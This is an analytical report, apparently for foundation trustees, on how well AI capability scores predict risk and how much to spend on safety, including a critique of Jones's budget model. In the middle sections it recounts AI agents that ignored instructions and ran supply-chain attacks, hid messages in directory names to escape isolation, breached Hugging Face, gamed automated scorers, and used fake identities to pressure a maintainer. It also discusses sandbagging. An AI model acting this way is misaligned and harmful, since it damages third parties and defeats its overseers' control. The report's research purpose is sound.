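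Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, the older Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. A trustee could easily read this as a capability trend in which each model is more skilled and more dangerous than the last.

Skill probably explains part of the gap. Many runs ended with the model stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA or unable to get a disposable email account. A more skilled model would get past those obstacles more often, even if it were no more inclined to attack.

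But skill can't explain the effect of changing the instructions. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, where it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed an attack in only 4 of 49. The attack rate fell more than sixfold with no change in capability, while the gap between Astra and Sol was less than fivefold. The two comparisons use different sets of scenarios, so the effects can't be compared precisely, but the wording of a prompt evidently can matter as much as a generation of progress.

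Astra often questioned in its written reasoning whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave this as a justification for attacking. It apparently did so more than the older models. Souly and colleagues think this may account for part of the increase, though they also saw Astra attack a target it had earlier described as probably real. The 29.2% therefore reflects a combination of skill, inclination and a suspicion that nothing real was at stake, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributed.

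OpenAI reports the opposite order from its own tests, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right, because AISI looked at one narrow kind of misbehavior on nearly impossible tasks and OpenAI looked more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A chart that ranks Astra above Sol in capability is equally compatible with either result.

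*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger AISI study, also found no simple link with capability. The researchers collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 made-up situations where a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each situation to see which ones changed the models' behavior.

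Instructions to pursue a goal, a conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted, and an explicit warning against misbehaving were among the biggest influences on how often models misbehaved. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to goal conflicts, though this varied a lot between models. Otherwise, Järviniemi and colleagues found no trend with capability towards or away from strategic behavior, such as misbehaving more when it would achieve the intended result. Because they studied what changes the rate of bad behavior and not the rate itself, the trustees can't use their results to determine whether more capable models misbehave more often. The results do suggest that the answer would depend heavily on how people set the models up.

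### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and relied on isolation to keep them from reaching the outside world or each other.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how the isolation failed. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, and by the end of the month some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July the agents started passing messages again, this time by hiding them in directory names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

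According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and another used them to run code on several of the company's servers. Ben Bernstein, a security specialist quoted in the article, thinks the trigger was about 200 impossible test tasks. Many agents responded by looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

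Less skilled agents couldn't have carried out the attack. But it also depended on the impossible tasks, the flawed package store and the exposed credentials, and a benchmark score doesn't reflect any of them. The remedies OpenAI announced were mostly about containment: tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments, closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and a faster response to alarms.

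How well containment worked depended partly on the agents' skill, though. The agents got around a system that OpenAI had already taken down and rebuilt once. Isolation that was good enough for last year's models may not contain this year's, which is a reason to follow capability forecasts even if all the money goes to containment.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor wrote the outside account of the attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the earlier weeks, when the isolation first failed.

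A second incident that month turned out better. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

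Resilience, the last row of the table, saved the project, and money can buy more of it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends fixing vulnerabilities within hours, monitoring continuously for intruders, and taking systems offline if nobody can patch them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, who says the tools already exist and only the urgency is new. If many organizations took this advice, the risk could fall even in a year when every capability indicator went up.

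### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

One test result can both overstate the danger and understate the capability. In Zero Energy, for example, the simulated network had no security staff watching it, and a setup error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. The models' safeguards were also off. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

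On the other hand, AISI regards the result as a minimum, because better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved it. Two models released in 2026 solved Zero Energy, although AISI had predicted that none would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that capability tests in general can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A model may fail a task only because the testers haven't found the right way to get the capability out of it.

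A capability score depends partly on the tools and instructions testers give the model. On a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded 5% of the time. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had based a safety budget on the first score would have badly underestimated what a model already in use could do.

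Barnett and Thiergart also worry that a dangerous skill could appear at the same time as the milder version testers hope to see first, leaving no warning. They worry too that a model that recognizes a test might underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. Astra's behavior suggests that recognizing a test can also distort results in the other direction, since a model may behave worse when it believes nothing is real.

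Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can't fix these problems under current methods. That seems right for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester discovered. But it's too pessimistic about misuse by amateurs, as they largely concede. If well-funded experts spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of a model and fail, a lone amateur will probably fail too. So a low score after a serious effort is decent evidence that amateurs can't get dangerous help from the model, weaker evidence that governments with their own specialists can't, and very weak evidence about what the model might do by itself.

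### From test results to claims about danger

When AI companies publish test results as evidence that a model is safe, they have often not explained how the scores support that conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on all four biology tests that OpenAI reported, but the company didn't explain how it knew that o3 had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind listed six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results to human performance. Readers couldn't tell which scores would have led either company to conclude that its model was unsafe.

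The companies could not have published a reliable conversion from scores to danger, because nobody had one. The Hong trial, which began to measure one, came out only in 2026. Publishing a score that is hard to interpret is also better than publishing none. But companies can give more useful information even without a full estimate of risk. When OpenAI classed Astra as critical, it described what the model had done, including an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. That description is far easier to connect to real harm than a percentage is. It still doesn't show how likely anyone is to carry out such an attack, which has to be estimated with other methods.

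The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will probably spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. On this view, the danger depends less on what a model can do than on how much power people give it and what controls they put around it. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. So Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses against misuse outside the model, such as email filters and software patching, and they think governments should concentrate on making society resilient.

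The July incidents support about half of this. Ordinary controls failed at OpenAI, an ordinary code review worked in the AISI case, and the NCSC's advice is the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But slow adoption didn't protect anyone, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't chosen to give them. If a model can do damage before anyone deploys it, how quickly hospitals and banks adopt AI is a poor guide to when the risk begins.

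Capability indicators are still useful, partly because capability is often necessary for harm. If no available model can help with a certain kind of attack, AI doesn't add to the risk of it, however careless the company or determined the attacker. A funder can therefore set some dangers aside for now, but only as confidently as testers can rule out the capability.

Testers can also measure capability before anyone is harmed. AISI tested Astra's behavior before its public release, in a simulation where a malicious contribution to an open-source project hurt nobody. Records of smaller failures come later than a capability score but much earlier than a catastrophe, and they reflect propensity and safeguards as well as skill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions 44 incidents, documented by METR by May 2026, in which agents deliberately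 acted against their users' intentions.

The third reason is that waiting can leave the public unprotected. A defense might take three years to build, while the harm it prevents begins one year after models acquire the necessary skill. If the trustees wait for the harm, the public goes three years without protection. If they start when testers first detect the skill, it goes two years. If they act on a forecast two years before the skill appears, the defense is ready on time. If the forecast is wrong, they may have paid for a defense that nobody needed yet. Waiting may well be cheaper for a harm like email fraud, where early losses are small and people can learn from them, but with an engineered pandemic there might be no clear evidence of harm until the catastrophe is under way.

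## Putting a probability on the harm

The trustees can't calculate the probability of a pandemic or a cyberattack from a capability score alone, but they can ask experts to estimate the danger at a given score. Some researchers split an attack into steps, ask how much AI would help with each step, and multiply the answers. Others ask directly how likely a disaster would be if AI reached a particular capability level.

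### Multiplying through a ransomware attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, started with one step of one attack. In its scenario, a crime group uses targeted emails to get into the network of a very large US company, then tries to install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at that step at 25% without AI. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked security experts how much AI would raise that chance.

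Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each of five puzzles, which had taken those teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI could solve. They estimated 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

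The second range is so wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the puzzles show. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model would help with it. For the fourth puzzle, the three experts in the first group settled on 55 to 60%, and the two in the second group both settled on 33%.

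Everyone had seen the same benchmark result, so more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't have settled the groups' disagreement. Murray and colleagues would prefer trials that directly measure how much attackers gain from AI. Their own study had only five experts left after they dropped two who had misread the question. Some participants also felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged their estimates upwards.

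SaferAI then built complete models of nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many groups attempt each kind of attack, how often each group tries, how often a try succeeds, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected damage per year.

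One of the nine is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. The estimate of how many groups do this starts from about 700 ransomware crews worldwide. Roughly a third are teams of about ten people. Of those teams, 40% target companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and 29% of those get in through unpatched software. That leaves about ten groups, each attempting about 200 attacks a year.

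An attack must succeed at nine steps, including breaking in, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network and encrypting the files. If each step succeeds about 74% of the time, all nine succeed only 6.4% of the time, which is the model's figure for attacks without AI. At that success rate, ten groups carry out 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery, for a total of about $100 million.

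Murray and colleagues asked how each number in the model would change if the criminals had an AI that could solve certain tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real security flaws. The table shows the product of the numbers' most likely values.

| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
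| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage per year | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

Most of the first increase comes from attacks succeeding more often. The number of attacks per group hardly changes, partly because attacking more often raises the risk of getting caught. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the last column may be the better guide to late 2026.

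Multiplying the most likely values makes the model easy to follow but is statistically unsound, because it ignores how uncertain and lopsided the estimates are. Murray and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random combinations from the estimated ranges. For the AI of October 2025, the middle 90% of results run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. That is a roughly 200-fold range for one kind of attack on one size of company, even though the model takes the AI's benchmark results as given.

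Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the numbers in the two AI columns by playing five kinds of security specialist, because nine attacks would have needed thousands of human estimates. Nine human experts also estimated this one scenario, and they expected a much larger increase in damage, in places more than ten times larger. For two of the other attacks, the simulated specialists' estimates imply that the AI of 2025 made criminals and spies less dangerous. This is partly because the estimates allow for the possibility that the tools could mislead skilled attackers, and partly because of a quirk in how they express uncertainty.

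Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but the trustees can still learn from how the model works. It assumes that every criminal can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond, so good safeguards and faster patching would both reduce the damage. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which could increase the damage.

The trustees also shouldn't treat one scenario as the whole of cyber risk. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the AI governance research group GovAI, looks at malicious programs that spread by themselves. Its median estimate of expected damage rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about a hundred times the ransomware figure, so a funder's choice of scenario can matter more than any likely change in a benchmark score.

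GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar calculation. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also does well in a study of the other tasks an attack would require. It estimates that the yearly probability of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic. Biologists and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with a lot of uncertainty.

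In a LessWrong discussion of SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader guessed that it would be better to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly about the outcome than to multiply estimates for each step. Asking directly avoids having to choose a benchmark for every step, but if two experts disagree tenfold, nobody can see which step they disagree about. The modeling team accepted a related criticism, that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their approach, and said they were adding simulated networks and records of real incidents.

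### Asking how likely an epidemic would be

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Participants estimated how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated this again assuming AI had gained various capabilities by early 2026.

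The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in the year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. With more than 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

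An expert who answers 1.5% may be considering more than the virology test. An AI that could match top virologists by early 2026 would probably be good at many other things, and it would have arrived sooner than most of the experts expected. These figures therefore don't show that passing the test would itself increase the risk fivefold. If a company trained a model specifically to pass the test, the risk might hardly change.

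Participants also estimated how much safeguards would help, though for a different capability. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with strong protection against jailbreaks, no public release of the most advanced models' weights, and a legal requirement that DNA synthesis companies screen customers and orders. The measures would remove about 90% of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

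That is encouraging for a funder because it estimates how much of the risk someone could remove. But the estimate assumes the measures exist and work. AISI has found a way around the safety rules of every system it tested, and a foundation can't pass a law covering every major economy. It can pay for better screening tools, or for people who argue for such a law, and then it has to guess how much that reduces the risk.

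The experts were badly wrong about when the capability would arrive. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. AI could probably also do well by then on long-form questions about creating a biological threat, another capability on the list.

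If the experts meant what they said, the trustees should now use 1.5%, since the condition has come true. But a later survey suggests that people don't update that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people in connection with the laboratory trial of novices, after o3 had matched the virologists. They asked about almost the same event in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%.

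The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the forecast. The group was also different, with 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, some of whom may not have known about the test. Still, the median forecast was about the same as before, even though a capability that experts had associated with a fivefold increase in risk had arrived. Perhaps a capability seems less alarming once it exists and no disaster has followed.

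The middle half of the 77 forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, again a 200-fold spread. The participants then learned that AI had given the novices no clear advantage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial in 2026 went differently. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half of the novices with AI did. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus only about doubles the expected risk, presumably because most people who could make a virus don't want to, and making one is only part of an attack.

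In biology, forecasts of AI's capabilities have been wrong in both directions, which is a reason for the trustees not to adjust every estimate upwards. Experts expected the benchmark result years too late, and then most forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were furthest off. Their median prediction was that 40% of novices with AI would succeed, compared with the superforecasters' 16% and the actual figure of 5%. The groups were small and these differences are noisy, but no simple correction would have fixed both mistakes.

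### When there is nothing to count

The ransomware model starts from data on real attacks, and the outbreak forecasts can at least draw on past epidemics and laboratory accidents. Nobody has comparable data on existential risk, so funders mostly have surveys instead.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

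The researchers' estimates depended on the wording of the question. Some answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the mention of losing control apparently made the danger easier to picture. An estimate that changes this much with the wording is not precise. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make the researchers experts in predicting its effects on the world.

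The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts by having people argue with each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to converge on good predictions.

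*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the report on a forecasting tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" among participants, with the largest disagreement about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

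Differences in expected benchmark progress did not account for the disagreement about AI risk. People who expected much the same progress could still disagree widely about whether AI would kill everyone, so watching the benchmarks may not settle the argument.

Suppose two trustees agree about everything on the capability chart, and both think there is an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. One thinks transformative AI would have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 4%. Their overall risk estimates are therefore 0.4% and 3.2%, close to the two medians in the tournament. If fast progress then made both certain that transformative AI would arrive, their estimates would rise to 0.5% and 4%, and the second trustee's would still be eight times the first's.

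Tracking capabilities would be useful to both trustees, since each would learn that the risk is a bit higher than they thought, but it would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement. To settle it, they'd need evidence about whether people can keep control of very capable systems, and even that might not be enough. One trustee could see the attack on Hugging Face as a failure of containment, while the other could see it as a case of a company finding the problem and tightening its controls.

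Forecasting in the tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and participants might give quite different numbers now. The experts may have entered the field because they were already worried, which would raise their estimates. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or so, usually about politics and economics, and that skill may not carry over to a question about 2100.

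According to the report, the most pressing practical question is why the superforecasters were so unmoved by the experts' much higher estimates. If they were right to be unmoved, the trustees should lean towards 0.38%. If they were just following their habit of betting against dramatic change, which serves them well on most questions, they could be wrong on this one.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

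In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these figures. They say there are only a few ways to get a trustworthy probability, and none of them works for existential risk from AI.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no such reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to take a rate. People have suggested some, but the risk looks high if advanced AI is compared to a more capable species displacing a weaker one, and tiny if it is compared to earlier technologies that people feared. The estimate depends almost entirely on the comparison, and the data provide no basis for choosing one.

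A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, even if no asteroid like it has ever hit us. Nobody has a theory of AI that would allow a similar calculation.

That leaves judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster has a track record to show that their judgment about such rare events is any good. Such a record would be hard to build even for a much less extreme risk. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic and another gives 1.5%. The first forecaster would then expect twenty years without an epidemic with 94% probability, and the second with 74%. If those years did pass without one, the evidence would favor the first forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1, and it would take some 190 such years to reach 10 to 1. Extinction forecasts are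 even harder to check, because nobody would be left to compare them if extinction happened.

I find it hard to see a good answer to the track record point about extinction, but there are better replies to the rest of the argument.

SaferAI points to nuclear power, where regulators have long relied on experts' estimates for accidents that have rarely or never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) borrows its approach from that industry. The comparison is fair for the ransomware model, which uses experts to adjust figures from real crimes. It is weak for AI extinction, where the estimate rests entirely on experts' guesses. Nuclear experts fill gaps in a system that is mostly understood, because engineers know how often pumps and valves break and understand the physics of a reactor.

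Murray and colleagues give another reason for publishing uncertain numbers, which is that specific estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree. Estimates can be useful in this way even if they aren't accurate enough to put into a budget. Their pilot study made it clear that the experts disagreed about whether hacking puzzles resemble real hacking, a question that can be studied, rather than about what AI can do. The Persuasion Tournament similarly ruled out expected benchmark progress as the explanation for the gap, although it didn't find the right explanation.

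A further reply is that nobody can avoid judging the probability. If the trustees turn down a $20 million proposal to reduce the risk of extinction, they are betting that the risk is small, that the money wouldn't reduce it much, or that it would do more good elsewhere. They are making that bet even if they don't write down a number, but a number would make it easier to check.

The trustees can choose some projects without estimating the probability of harm. Faster software patching and better disease surveillance, for example, would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. But they need a rough probability to decide whether to fund research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, because that research is mostly useful if such systems arrive and are hard to control. A trustee who thinks the chance of that is one in a million should reject the grant, while one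 who thinks it's 3% might well fund it.

How strong the evidence needs to be also depends on who is deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor write about governments, which have to justify restrictions to people who reasonably disagree with them. If a government bans the release of certain models because the median expert in a tournament said 3%, the developers it stops can fairly ask why it didn't use the median superforecaster's estimate instead. A private foundation that pays for research forces nothing on anyone, so it can act on weaker evidence, although its trustees still have to explain why they didn't spend the money on something else, such as malaria nets.

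I therefore think the trustees can use the cyber and biology estimates to compare projects, as long as they remember that each has a roughly 200-fold range. I would use the extinction figures for little more than testing a decision. The medians run from 0.38% among superforecasters to 5% among AI researchers (10% in the narrower version of the question), so I would recompute any budget based on a 1% risk at both ends of that range. If the trustees would choose the same proposal each time, they don't need to know which group is right.

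## How large the budget should be

Suppose the trustees use a 1% chance that AI kills everyone as a trial figure. To get a budget from it, they need a way to convert that chance into dollars. Governments already have one for smaller dangers.

US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, a figure that reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain that agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's figures ranged from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

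*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. But 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and no available measure does that.

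Americans cut back their economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. This comparison gave Jones, an economist at Stanford, the idea that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile to reduce AI risk.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't enough to set a budget. About 1.3 million Americans still died, so the 4% sacrifice didn't eliminate the 0.3% risk. It also may not have been the right amount. In earlier work, Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people. The sacrifice was also short, while AI safety spending might have to continue for a decade or more. And as Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, people who stayed home mostly protected themselves. One country's spending to prevent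 extinction would protect every other country too.

### Jones's rule

Jones imagines a typical person living through a period of several years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person divides income between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*, and everyone else does the same. The chance of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize

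*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit from consuming during the period, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

To get a share of income, multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by *u*′(*c*) × *c*. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the left side becomes *s*/(1 − *s*), and the right side becomes a product of three things:

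*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

The first, η, is the elasticity of risk to spending, or the percentage the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption.

For a rough case, Jones multiplies an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a *v* of 180 ($10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000). The result is 1.8%, so it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP. He regards the inputs as low.

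Under this rule, the budget depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.001, the budget would be 0.18%. No survey of AI experts and no capability benchmark measures this elasticity.

### The full model and the forecast

The rough case treats the elasticity and the risk as fixed, though both change as people spend more. Jones therefore assumes a particular curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

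Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly it does so. The baseline assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Giving up each further dollar hurts more as consumption shrinks.

The best share in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, almost nine times the share in the rough case. Most of the difference comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, compared with Jones's cautious guess of 0.01.

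A capability forecast directly sets only one input to this model, the number of years left. In Jones's results, shorter timelines call for a larger annual budget but a smaller total. If the danger is five years away, the best share of GDP to spend is 16.9% a year, which adds up to about 0.85 of a year's GDP. If it is twenty years away, the best share is 10.2% a year, because more years of spending can make up for less in each, and the total is about two years' GDP.

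The forecast can also affect the estimated size of the risk, but only if someone assumes the two are connected. METR's time horizon doesn't measure risk, so a trustee who sees it double and raises the risk from 1% to 2% is adding their own judgement. In the model, that judgement affects the best share more than the date does. Doubling the risk raises the best share from 15.8% to 23.2%, and halving it lowers the share to 8.3%.

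Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2%, the removable fraction between 0% and 100%, the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million, the time left between 5 and 20 years, and how well spending works. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP, and in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing.

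### A mismatch of years

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This is odd because, at $10 million a life, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 per person, much less than it costs.

The recommended budget, 15.8% of GDP for ten years, also appears to cost more than it is worth. It would cost about $134,000 per person. Jones reports that it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person.

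The cause is a mismatch of units. The model's period lasts ten years, and Jones sets income for the whole period equal to 1, so one year's GDP is one tenth of a unit, as a footnote confirms. On that scale, a life worth 180 years of consumption should count as 18, but Jones enters it as 180. This overstates the value of survival relative to spending by a factor of ten.

The mistake is visible in the approximation Jones gives to build intuition. He subtracts a term for the cost-effectiveness of spending from a term for willingness to pay, and gets 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or 40% of GDP. But the 0.60 is 60% of one year's GDP, as he writes, and the 0.20 is 20% of ten years' GDP. In years of GDP, the difference is 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the best budget is zero.

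The full model has the same unit mismatch as the approximation. Another footnote mentions scaling down the value of life "by the period length", but this is a smaller adjustment than the missing correction. It accounts for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live having only 30 left after a ten-year wait. Solving Jones's equation with that adjustment and the mismatched units gives 15.8%, 16.9% and 10.2% for dangers ten, five and twenty years away, exactly the figures he reports. The check therefore holds, and the March 2025 draft contains an error.

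The table shows what happens to some of his results when spending and the value of life are in the same units.

| Case | Best share of GDP per year, as reported | With matching units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
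| Counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

In the corrected baseline, even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The correction also raises the share of cases in which spending nothing is best from 33% to roughly 85%, across the ranges Jones used in his simulations. If the risk could be anything up to 10%, spending nothing would still be best about half the time.

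Later versions don't show a correction. Jones's August 2025 slides have the same parameters, the same 60% minus 20%, and the same simulation results. The abstracts of the NBER working paper and the published chapter both keep the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reported an average slightly above 8% and zero in about a third of the simulations.

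The rule is sound, but Jones put the wrong numbers into the model. When the units match, the correct budget is 15.8% for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%, which is the median estimate among AI researchers. Someone who takes those risk estimates seriously can still use the model to justify a very large budget.

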